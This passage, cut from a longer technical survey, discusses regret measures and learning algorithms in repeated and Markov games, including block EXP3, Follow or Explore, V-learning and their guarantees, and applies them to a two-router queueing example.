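Let x be the number of rounds in which the player earns 1, and y the number of rounds in which it earns ½. The player's total is x + y/2. With the history held fixed, always choosing 0 would have earned x + y, so external regret is at least y/2. After earning 1, the player must choose 1 twice before it can earn anything again, so 3x + y is at most T + 2.

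If external regret is low, y must be a vanishing share of T. Since x is at most about T/3, the player earns at most about T/3. Always choosing 1 would have earned about T/2, so policy regret is at least about T/6.

If policy regret is low, the player must earn about T/2. The limit on 3x + y caps the player's total at T/2 + 1 − x/2, so x must be a vanishing share of T and y must be almost equal to T. External regret is then about T/2.

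The theorem is correct, but its published proof includes the claim that a player with low external regret earns almost nothing in this game. That claim is too strong, because a player who repeats 1, 1, 0 earns a third per round with no external regret.

### When both players are learning

Block learning does not lead two learners to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both use the block version of EXP3 with the same block length and start their blocks at the same time. Neither reacts to the other until the next block, so each block works like one round of the ordinary game. Defection always gives a higher payoff in that game, so both players learn to defect. In games without a state, such players behave like ordinary EXP3 learners but learn more slowly.

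Ordinary EXP3 can also have low policy regret against another slow learner. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved this for cases where both players have low external regret and both algorithms are "stable", meaning that recent actions have little effect on them. One round changes EXP3's probabilities by at most 3γ on average, summed over all actions. With γ = 0.001, changing a player's last ten actions would therefore shift the rival's probabilities by at most about 0.06. The rival hardly reacts within ten rounds, so accounting for its reaction makes little difference to the regret.

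Policy regret in the theorem is based on changing only the player's last m actions, with m much smaller than √T, so it can miss gains that take longer to appear. In the price competition with 21 possible prices, a seller could gain by keeping its price high until its rival learned to raise its own. That seller may have low policy regret over a short window even though a permanently higher price would increase its profit, so low policy regret in this sense does not establish a long-run equilibrium.

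It does establish a weaker condition, which Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call a policy equilibrium. Suppose each player reacts only to the other's previous action. A function f gives player 1's response to each action by player 2, and g gives player 2's response to each action by player 1. In every round, a pair (f, g) drawn from a fixed distribution π determines the next actions. Play is then a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current one.

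The distribution π is a policy equilibrium if this chain has a long-run distribution σ of joint actions such that, for every fixed action c,

E_σ[u_1(a, b)] ≥ E_π[u_1(c, g(c))],

and the same holds for player 2. The right side is what player 1 would earn by always choosing c, given how player 2 would respond.

Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating satisfy this condition. Each earns 3, and a player who always defected would face constant defection and earn 1. Their play is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because defecting would earn 5 if the other player kept cooperating.

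Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, so mutual defection is one too. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that average play between two EXP3 learners approaches the set of policy equilibria. But this set is even larger than the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which already includes outcomes far from any Nash equilibrium.

### Trying out whole strategies

Some earlier algorithms compare strategies, such as tit-for-tat, instead of single actions. The Strategic Experts Algorithm, which De Farias and Megiddo published in 2003, chooses from a list of strategies called experts. It usually follows the expert with the best results so far but occasionally tries another, and it follows each one for longer and longer periods.

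According to Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, the guarantee requires a "flexible" opponent, meaning that every expert e has a long-run payoff μ_e that does not depend on earlier play. If the player uses e for s rounds, the average payoff must differ from μ_e by at most c/s^r in expectation, for some constants c and r > ¼. Tit-for-tat is flexible, because earlier play affects only one round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the average from cooperating for s rounds is within 3/s of its long-run value, and the average from defecting is within 4/s.

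*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) develops the same idea into an algorithm called Follow or Explore, which also has a known rate of convergence. In block t, it picks an expert at random with probability t^(−1/4). Otherwise, it adds random noise to the experts' estimated past results and picks the best. The chosen expert then plays for the whole block. Blocks gradually get longer, so the learner does not need to know how long the opponent's memory is. The average regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/10), and other settings bring the rate close to T^(−1/3), the rate of block EXP3.

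Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested a faster version with 16 experts. Each expert based its next move on both players' moves in the previous round. Games lasted 20,000 rounds, and blocks were about seven rounds long by the end.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Follow or Explore learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with a harsher version that cooperated only after three cooperative moves in a row. A Bayesian planner that looked eight rounds ahead learned much faster, but it never discovered that three cooperative moves would get the harsher opponent to cooperate.

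Two copies of Follow or Explore usually ended up defecting against each other. They did better in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection pays 2, and a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. They learned to cooperate in almost half of the Stag Hunt runs. So even when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the one-shot game and pays the most, two copies may not reach it.

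### Opponents who come and go

The opponent may also be a series of people who each stay for a short time. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a police chief who decides each day how heavily to check for speeding in a tourist town. The chief's payoffs are as follows.

| | Drivers speed | Drivers obey the limit |
|---|---|---|
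| Heavy checks | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Light checks | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Light checks always give a higher payoff on the day itself, so an ordinary no-regret learner ends up using them. But suppose each tourist stays for seven days, obeys the limit on the first day, and speeds from then on unless there have been heavy checks. Light checks every day earn 1 + 6 · 0.2 = 2.2 over the week, while heavy checks on the first day and light ones afterwards earn 0.7 + 6 · 1 = 6.7.

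In a bounded-memory game, payoffs can depend on the current actions and the last m publicly observed outcomes. Blocki and colleagues measure k-adaptive regret by comparing the learner with the best strategy on a list. In this comparison, the opponent can react to that strategy within each window of about k rounds, but otherwise repeats what the real opponent did. In the example, k-adaptive regret includes the effect of Monday's checks on how the same tourist drives on Tuesday, but not any effect on next week's tourists.

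Their algorithm treats each stretch of about T^(1/4) rounds as one round of a larger game. With N strategies on the list, its average regret is at most

(m + 4√(N log N)) / T^(1/4).

The difficulty is that N can be very large. With two possible outcomes per day and a memory of seven days, there are 2^7 = 128 possible histories. A strategy assigns light or heavy checks to each history, so there are 2^128 strategies. Blocki and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can minimise k-adaptive regret against all such strategies unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the opponent never starts afresh, no algorithm can do it, efficient or not.

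An opponent that remembers only the last k rounds is not necessarily easier to handle, because it can encode earlier events in its own actions and keep passing the information forward.

### Comparing with strategies that react

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, extended the comparison to strategies that respond to the history and change over time. If J_T is a player's total expected loss over T rounds, its repeated policy regret is

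R_T = J_T(actual strategies) − min J_T(alternative strategies, opponents' strategies).

The opponents' strategies stay the same, but their actions may change because they respond to a different history. Two tit-for-tat players have almost no repeated policy regret. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most either can gain over the entire game is 2 points, by defecting in the last round.

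No player can guarantee low repeated policy regret without restrictions on the comparison strategy and the opponents. Suppose an opponent always shows the side of a coin that the player is less likely to guess. The player is wrong at least half the time on average, while a strategy that could change freely every round would always have guessed correctly. Liu and colleagues proved that a guarantee is possible only if the comparison strategy changes slowly overall and neither it nor the opponents have perfect memory.

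They give three algorithms for learning under such restrictions. The first requires a way to solve optimisation problems that may be computationally intractable. The other two avoid this requirement by changing the measure of regret or adding assumptions.

One of them minimises a "local" version of regret, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time and includes the effects on later rounds. Its guarantee holds only if opponents react weakly to past play. With two players, an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.5 after one history must cooperate with probability between about 0.44 and 0.56 after any other. Tit-for-tat reacts far more strongly than this, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

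The other minimises repeated policy regret itself. Every player must remember only a fixed number of rounds and use each action with some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player that occasionally makes a random move would qualify. The opponents' strategies must also change slowly. If the total change stays bounded, halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

These algorithms need the probabilities with which opponents would respond to different histories. An EXP3 player sees only its own payoff, so the guarantees do not apply under bandit feedback.

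Liu and colleagues also show that if every player has low repeated policy regret over a long stretch, repeating their sequence of strategies forever gives an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain much by deviating, whatever has happened so far. The result covers only deviations that change slowly over time, and it does not guarantee that players who all use one of the algorithms will reach such an equilibrium. For the local version, Liu and colleagues warn that running their algorithm may not produce an equilibrium, and they leave developing a suitable algorithm to future work. A separate algorithm computes an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, with an error of order T^(−2/7) after T iterations.

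In a simulated Stag Hunt, minimising the local version led players to the better equilibrium more often. Both players earned 1 if they hunted the stag together and 0.5 if both hunted hares. If only one hunted the stag, that player earned 0.1 and the other 0.8. A player who considers only the current round therefore prefers the stag only if the other hunts it more than two thirds of the time. The experiment covered 10,000 random starting points, but it used one small game in which the better outcome is already a per-round equilibrium.

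### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Poland and Hutter illustrate permanent mistakes with a choice between praying and cursing. A player who always prays stays in heaven and never suffers a loss, but a player who curses even once goes to hell and suffers the maximum loss forever. A learner that doesn't know the rules has to try both actions, so it ends up in hell.

Follow or Explore is guaranteed to do well in the long run if a good strategy can always return to the best course of play within a fixed number of rounds. Tit-for-tat allows this, since one cooperative move restores cooperation. But suppose a player in hell at round t can return to heaven by praying for t rounds in a row. Follow or Explore still explores in about one block out of 32 after a million blocks, so it almost never prays for long enough, and with probability 1 it eventually stays in hell.

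Ordinary learners can cause a similar problem even when they are not designed to punish. Under fictitious play, a player chooses the best response to the frequencies of its partner's past actions. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that in a coordination game, if the partner has played one action for n rounds and then switches to another, such a player may not respond until the partner has played the new action for more than n rounds. A trial of any fixed length therefore becomes too short once the history is long enough.

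A learner's partner is "open-ended" if any expert the learner commits to has the same long-run payoff after every history, so past mistakes do no permanent harm. In a game where both players earn 1 for choosing the same one of N actions and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm still has an open-ended partner against which it falls well short of the best fixed action. With ten actions, the shortfall can be almost 0.32 per round, and the bound approaches ½ as N grows.

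The proof first covers a learner that eventually commits to one action. Its partner plays at random until the learner has probably settled, then coordinates only on an action the learner is unlikely to have chosen. If a learner never stops exploring, its partner coordinates only after the learner has repeated the same action for longer than it is likely to. If a learner might do either, at least one of these partners causes a large enough shortfall.

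EXP3 with a fixed exploration rate never stops exploring, so with ten actions and γ = 0.1, it repeats its previous action with probability at most 0.91 in each round. If its partner plays at random until EXP3 has repeated an action 57 times in a row, and raises this requirement by eight after every switch, EXP3 has at least a 99% chance of never meeting the requirement, however long the game lasts. In that case it earns about 0.1 per round, although committing to any action would eventually have earned 1 per round.

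The partner in this proof knows the learner's algorithm and uses that knowledge in a way that hurts them both. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that learners usually fail with ordinary partners. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have reason to expect a benefit. They leave developing algorithms for such partners to future work.

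### Could blocks help in the queueing game?

Policy regret measured against single actions does not solve the problem of the two routers that crowd the fast server. Neither router would clear more packets by always using the slow server, so neither has any policy regret. The comparison has to include a mixture of the two servers, such as using the slow one in 10% of rounds.

Suppose router A chooses among these three options in long blocks, while router B always uses the fast server. The table shows how many packets A would clear per round, ignoring random fluctuations and assuming both queues were empty before the previous block.

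| A's choice in the previous block | Always fast | Slow in 10% of rounds | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Slow in 10% of rounds | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Always slow | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

These numbers do not depend on block length, because a longer block on the slow server leaves a proportionally larger backlog, and clearing it raises the next block's average by the same amount. The T^(2/3) guarantee requires the effect of earlier blocks to become negligible as blocks get longer, so it does not apply to this game.

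Still, the 10% mixture does best in every row. A block version of EXP3 that had it as an option would therefore tend to choose it more often over time, at least while B kept using the fast server. Learning could be very slow, because the differences are small. With three options, EXP3's regret bound falls below 0.01 per round only after about 228,000 blocks.

If B were learning too, A's results would also depend on B's experiments and on the backlogs those experiments left behind. None of the guarantees for block learning covers that case. Low policy regret alone cannot ensure stability, since queues still grow in the counterexample by Sentenac and colleagues.

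## Can bandit learners succeed if they observe the state and estimate future value?

A bandit learner can learn to give up reward now for more reward later if it observes the state, keeps separate weights for each state, and adds the estimated value of the next state to its payoff. If all players learn this way, they can use their records to construct a coarse correlated equilibrium or, in a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium. But their play may never settle while they are learning. These methods also require observing the state, which the routers in the queueing game cannot do.

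### A machine that needs servicing

Suppose a factory owner has a machine that is either good or worn. In each round, the owner can run it or service it.

| Machine | Run | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Earns 1, and the machine becomes worn | Earns 0, and the machine stays good |
| Worn | Earns 0.2, and the machine stays worn | Earns 0, and the machine becomes good |

Running the machine always earns at least 0.2 more in the current round than servicing it, so EXP3 learns to run it all the time and earns about 0.2 per round. Alternating between the two actions would earn 0.5. Policy regret measured against single actions does not capture this loss, because the only other fixed choice, always servicing, earns nothing. The best fixed randomisation services the machine in 37.5% of rounds and earns about 0.31.

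The learner needs both separate weights for good and worn machines and an estimate of how much more a good machine will earn later. With separate weights alone, the owner of a worn machine would still compare 0.2 with 0 and choose to run it. The version of EXP3 that Affonso tested has this limitation.

### One learner in each state

A Markov decision process is a Markov game with a single player. In *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) and the longer *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009), the rewards in such a process can change every round, but the rules that determine the next state stay fixed.

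The player could treat each complete plan as a single action and use an ordinary no-regret algorithm. But with 10 actions and 20 states there are 10^20 plans. The MDP-E algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues instead puts a separate no-regret learner in each state. After each round, it gives the learner in state s the following value for each action a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄ + E[Q(s′, π)].

Here r̄ is the long-run average reward of the player's current policy π, s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, π) is the average of Q in s′ when the player draws its action from π. Q(s, a) is therefore the total reward, relative to r̄ per round, that the player would get by choosing a in state s and then following π.

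These separate learners work together because of an identity. For any other policy π′,

r̄(π′) − r̄(π) = Σ_s d′(s) · [Q(s, π′) − Q(s, π)],

where d′(s) is the share of rounds that π′ would spend in state s. The expression in brackets is what the learner in state s would gain by switching to π′. Since the rules for the next state are fixed, the shares d′(s) never change. If every learner has low regret, the whole policy does too.

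The identity concerns long-run averages, but the player's actual state also depends on its earlier policies. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore require learners that change their probabilities slowly. For K actions and T rounds, the leading term in the regret bound is 4τ²√(ln K / T) per round, where the mixing time τ measures how quickly the starting state stops mattering. This term doesn't depend on the number of states. With two actions and τ = 10, it is about 0.33 after a million rounds and 0.03 after 100 million.

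MDP-E requires the transition probabilities and the reward that every action would have earned in every state. Neu, György and colleagues, in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, replaced the second requirement with an EXP3-style estimate. Their learner divides the observed reward by the probability of the chosen action and by the probability of being in the current state, which it calculates from its state and action N rounds earlier. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The learner still needs the transition probabilities, every state must occur often enough under every policy, and the rewards must be fixed in advance.

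### How V-learning works

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that works with several players and does not require knowing the transition probabilities. The game is played in episodes of H steps, and every episode starts in the same state. Each player sees the current state and its own reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

Each player has a separate bandit learner for every combination of state s and step h. It also keeps an estimate V_h(s) of the total reward it can earn from that step to the end of the episode. This estimate starts at H + 1 − h, the highest total possible. At each step, the player does the following:

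1. **Act.** Draw an action from the learner's probabilities for the current state and step, then observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. **Update the value.** If this is the t-th visit to state s at step h, change a running estimate U_h(s) to (1 − α_t) · U_h(s) + α_t · (r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t), where α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t).
3. **Limit the value.** Set V_h(s) to U_h(s) or H + 1 − h, whichever is smaller.
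4. **Update the bandit.** Give the learner a loss of (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H for the chosen action, and let it adjust its probabilities.

The bonus β_t, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, keeps the estimates for rarely visited states high, so the player has a reason to visit them. The step size α_t gives recent visits more weight because earlier ones relied on poorer estimates of future value.

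The fourth step can use any bandit algorithm whose regret is low with high probability when later rounds count more than earlier ones. Plain EXP3's guarantee does not meet this condition because it gives all rounds equal weight and holds only on average. Jin and colleagues use a suitable version of follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes exponential weights.

In the machine example, suppose each episode has two steps and starts with a worn machine. In the second step, running is best because the episode then ends. V_2(good) is therefore 1, and V_2(worn) eventually falls from its starting value of 1 to about 0.2.

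In the first step, running the machine is worth 0.2 + V_2(worn), while servicing it is worth V_2(good) = 1. Running starts at 1.2 and looks better until V_2(worn) drops below 0.8. The losses eventually approach 0.8 for running and 0.5 for servicing, so the learner learns to service the machine first and run it second. This earns 1 per episode, compared with 0.4 for an EXP3 learner that always runs it.

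### What V-learning guarantees

Jin and colleagues prove that when every player uses V-learning independently, H⁵SK/ε² episodes are enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to construct an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε per episode by deviating. S is the number of states, and K is the largest number of actions any player has. This is a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a coarse correlated equilibrium in all other games. With a different bandit learner, the players can construct a correlated equilibrium, but the number of episodes then grows with K² instead of K.

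With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the formula gives about 100 million episodes. Adding players barely changes this number. By contrast, with ten players who each have ten actions, a method that estimates the value of every combination of actions would need 10^10 estimates in each state.

The players assemble the equilibrium from their records after learning:

1. They draw one of the past episodes at random.
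2. At each step, they look up the visits to the current state at that step before the drawn episode. They draw one of these visits, with more weight on recent ones, and use the action probabilities from that visit.
3. They continue from the episode in which that visit took place and repeat the second step.

In zero-sum games, each player can make these draws separately. In other games, the players can still learn without communicating, but before they use the result they must share a random seed once so that they all draw the same visits.

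This is weaker than convergence of play, because the players may never use the assembled policy while they are learning. With one state and one step per episode, V-learning is an ordinary bandit algorithm, so the players' action probabilities could keep cycling in Matching Pennies.

### Zero-sum games in which play does converge

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, designed learners whose current policies converge. They started from EXP3-IX and added a term that pulls each player's action probabilities towards the uniform distribution, less strongly over time. In Markov games, each state has its own learner, and payoffs include an estimate of future value. The players see the state and their own payoffs but not each other's actions.

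The result for Markov games requires that the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below a fixed limit, whatever policies the players use. The exploitability gap of the current policies then shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0.

For games where some states may be unreachable, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker property called path convergence. They measure the players' distance from equilibrium only in the states the players visit, and assume that both players will play optimally from the next round on. The average of this distance shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/10).

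*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) improved the first rate to t^(−1/4) under the same conditions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds at the new rate and at least a billion at the old one. The new exponent matches the limit that Fiegel and colleagues proved for games without a state, which are a special case of Markov games.

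Each player in a Markov game tries to learn from payoffs that include its own changing value estimates. If these estimates change quickly, the learner in a rarely visited state may face a different game on every visit, but if they change slowly, they take longer to become accurate. Zhang uses two sets of estimates to avoid this trade-off. One follows the latest observations closely. The players use the other to learn their policies, and it changes only after every state has occurred at least once, and then only by a small amount.

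The players also use a penalty that keeps their action probabilities away from zero. They weaken it over time, but more slowly when the two sets of estimates are far apart. The algorithm does not need to know how long it takes to get from one state to another. If only one player uses the algorithm and the opponent's policy converges, the player using it eventually earns as much as it would with a best response.

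### Why general Markov games are harder

The identity behind MDP-E no longer holds when other players affect the next state. As those players learn, they change the transition probabilities that a player faces, and therefore the shares d′(s). Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, identify this as the central obstacle to extending the usual no-regret argument to Markov games.

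The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on its type. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time a state occurs. According to a 2023 result by Daskalakis and colleagues, cited by Yorulmaz and colleagues, finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in a discounted Markov game, where later rewards count for less. The problem is therefore probably intractable. V-learning's policies are not stationary, because they can depend on the step and the history. Because episodes end, the players can learn the value of the last step first and work backwards.

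A separate result concerns regret during learning. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, compare each player with the best single strategy for an entire episode, which may react to everything the player has seen in that episode. They prove the following:

- **Two players:** unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm, no efficient algorithm can give both players low regret in every game if they choose their actions independently, based only on the current state and step.
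- **Three players:** the same is true even if the players' strategies can use the whole history, under the slightly stronger assumption that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve all PPAD problems either.
- **Many players in an unknown game:** any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power it has.

These results apply even if a central controller chooses the policies, as long as the players randomise independently. V-learning is efficient and its players choose independently while learning, so the results imply that its play during learning cannot have low regret in every game, assuming the first result's condition on PPAD.

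The proof shows that low regret would make it possible to find Nash equilibria efficiently. In rough outline, each of T episodes consists of many rounds of a two-player game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. A player who deviates does not know which of the T policies the opponent is using, but can narrow it down from the opponent's earlier moves. After a number of rounds that grows only with ln T, the player can predict the opponent well and choose a best response. If both players have low regret, even this strategy gains little, so at some point they must already have been close to a Nash equilibrium.

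A player can achieve low regret more easily when compared only with policies that depend on the current state and step. Such policies cannot use earlier moves to identify the opponent's policy.

Opponents who do not use the same learning rule can make learning even harder. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and an opponent who sees the learner's actions has chosen a secret sequence. The learner earns 1 at the end if it matches the entire sequence and nothing otherwise. Each failure rules out only one of 1,048,576 sequences, so finding the right one takes about half a million episodes on average. Every extra step doubles this number. A strategy that plays the secret sequence would earn 1 in every episode, so the learner has high regret until it finds that sequence.

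Learning may also be computationally hard when transition rules change. Even-Dar and colleagues concluded in 2004 that it is, but *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) pointed out an apparent gap in their proof, which assumes that the learner chooses a complete deterministic plan before it sees each state. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite 2013 work by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues as showing that the problem can be intractable.

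### Independent learning that works slowly

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues showed that players who learn independently can reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in discounted Markov games. Unlike with V-learning, the players need no shared random numbers and have low regret while learning, even compared with strategies that react to the history.

The method limits how quickly the shares d′(s) change by having players adjust their policies more slowly in the early steps of an episode than in the later ones. The probability of reaching a later state depends only on the steps before it, where policies change more slowly, so the learner in that state has time to adapt.

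The method is slow when episodes are long. If players learn the exact expected result of every action in every state, the average regret after T episodes of H steps is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving the regret then takes about five times as many episodes when H = 2, and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10.

Discounting helps because distant rewards matter little, so the players can ignore those after a certain step. For a fixed discount factor, the number of steps they need to consider grows only with ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, growing faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Even so, if each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before and ε = 0.1, the players need to consider 51 steps, and the theorem requires more than 10^66 episodes.

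If players see only the states, their own actions and their own payoffs, they keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes and estimate the value of each action from the results. This method requires every state to occur with at least some minimum probability whenever all players explore.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve this for every desired accuracy if the players randomise independently in each episode. The proof assumes that the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. In discounted games, independent players can therefore reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, but probably not efficiently.

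### When each player has its own private state

The original argument for MDP-E still holds if no player can affect another player's state. Suppose several factory owners each have a machine like the one above, and the price of their product depends on how many machines are running. Rivals can then change an owner's earnings but not the condition of the owner's machine. Each owner therefore faces changing rewards but fixed rules for the next state, as in the model of Even-Dar and colleagues.

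Suppose that after every round, each owner learns what each action would have earned on average with a good machine and with a worn one, given its rivals' current policies and the likely condition of their machines. If all the owners use MDP-E, their policies do not depend on random draws, so the regret bound applies to all of them at once. Their average play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium in which no owner could gain by committing to one stationary policy. The theorem also requires the effect of a machine's starting condition to fade quickly under every policy, so wear and repair would have to be partly random.

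Bandit feedback makes this harder to prove. The owners would learn from random results, and a rival's later choices could depend on an owner's past actions. Neu and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it requires rewards to be fixed in advance. Yorulmaz and colleagues report that Erez and colleagues proved low regret for independent learners whose actions affect each other's losses but not each other's transitions. That result measures each player's regret only against policies that do not use the history.

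### Hidden states and opponents who react

In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (June 2026), Arora considered a learner who cannot see the state directly and faces an opponent who chooses a policy for each episode by applying a fixed rule to the learner's last m policies. Policy regret here compares the learner with the best fixed policy instead of the best single action.

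The learner keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. Each model describes both the game and the opponent's response rule. The learner picks the policy that earns the most reward under the most favourable model and uses it for a series of episodes. Each series can be twice as long as the last, but the learner ends one early if the data contradict its model. It rarely changes policy, so it loses little reward while the opponent adjusts.

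After T episodes, policy regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The earlier limit of T^(2/3) for bandit learners does not apply because its proof uses payoffs that drift over time. In Arora's setting, the game and the response rule stay fixed, so data from early episodes remain useful. Ignoring constants, average policy regret after a million episodes is 0.001 at the √T rate and 0.01 at the T^(2/3) rate.

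The theorem has two main conditions:

- **Smooth responses:** a small change in the learner's policy can cause only a small change in the opponent's. Within an episode, the opponent may still react sharply to individual actions, as tit-for-tat does.
- **Informative observations:** if two models of the game differ in a way that matters, the learner must be able to tell them apart from a short series of observations.

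An extension covers opponents whose memory fades at a geometric rate. It does not cover an opponent using EXP3, because the payoffs that opponent observed early on continue to affect its weights. The theorem also assumes that the opponent's response rule is fixed, so it does not establish an equilibrium between two learners.

### Could the queues use these methods?

The queueing game violates several assumptions behind these results.

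| Assumption | Queueing game |
|---|---|
| Players observe the shared state | A router sees its own packets but not the other backlogs |
| The number of states is finite | Backlogs and packet ages have no upper limit |
| Episodes restart, or every state keeps recurring | Backlogs carry over and may grow forever |
| One player's gain is the other's loss, for convergence to a Nash equilibrium | Both routers benefit when the queues are stable |

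The unknown service rates are a smaller obstacle because V-learning and Zhang's algorithm don't require known transition probabilities, although MDP-E and the method of Neu and colleagues do.

Two routers that could see whose packet was older could keep both queues stable, but learning to do this with V-learning could take far too long. Suppose the routers could see both packet ages, the game restarted every 1,000 rounds, and ages were capped at 1,000. There would be about a million states, and the formula for V-learning gives about 2 · 10^19 episodes to get within 0.01 packets per round of an equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms. V-learning does not use the fact that similar backlogs call for similar choices, but a method designed for queues could.

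A router could instead treat only its own backlog as the state, as the learners do in the queue with penalties for late jobs. But in the original game, a router's chance of clearing a packet also depends on the ages of packets it cannot see. The same backlog can therefore lead to different results at different times, so the guarantees for V-learning no longer apply. Arora's theorem allows hidden states, but only in finite, episodic games, and no one has shown that a router's record of cleared and returned packets would be informative enough.
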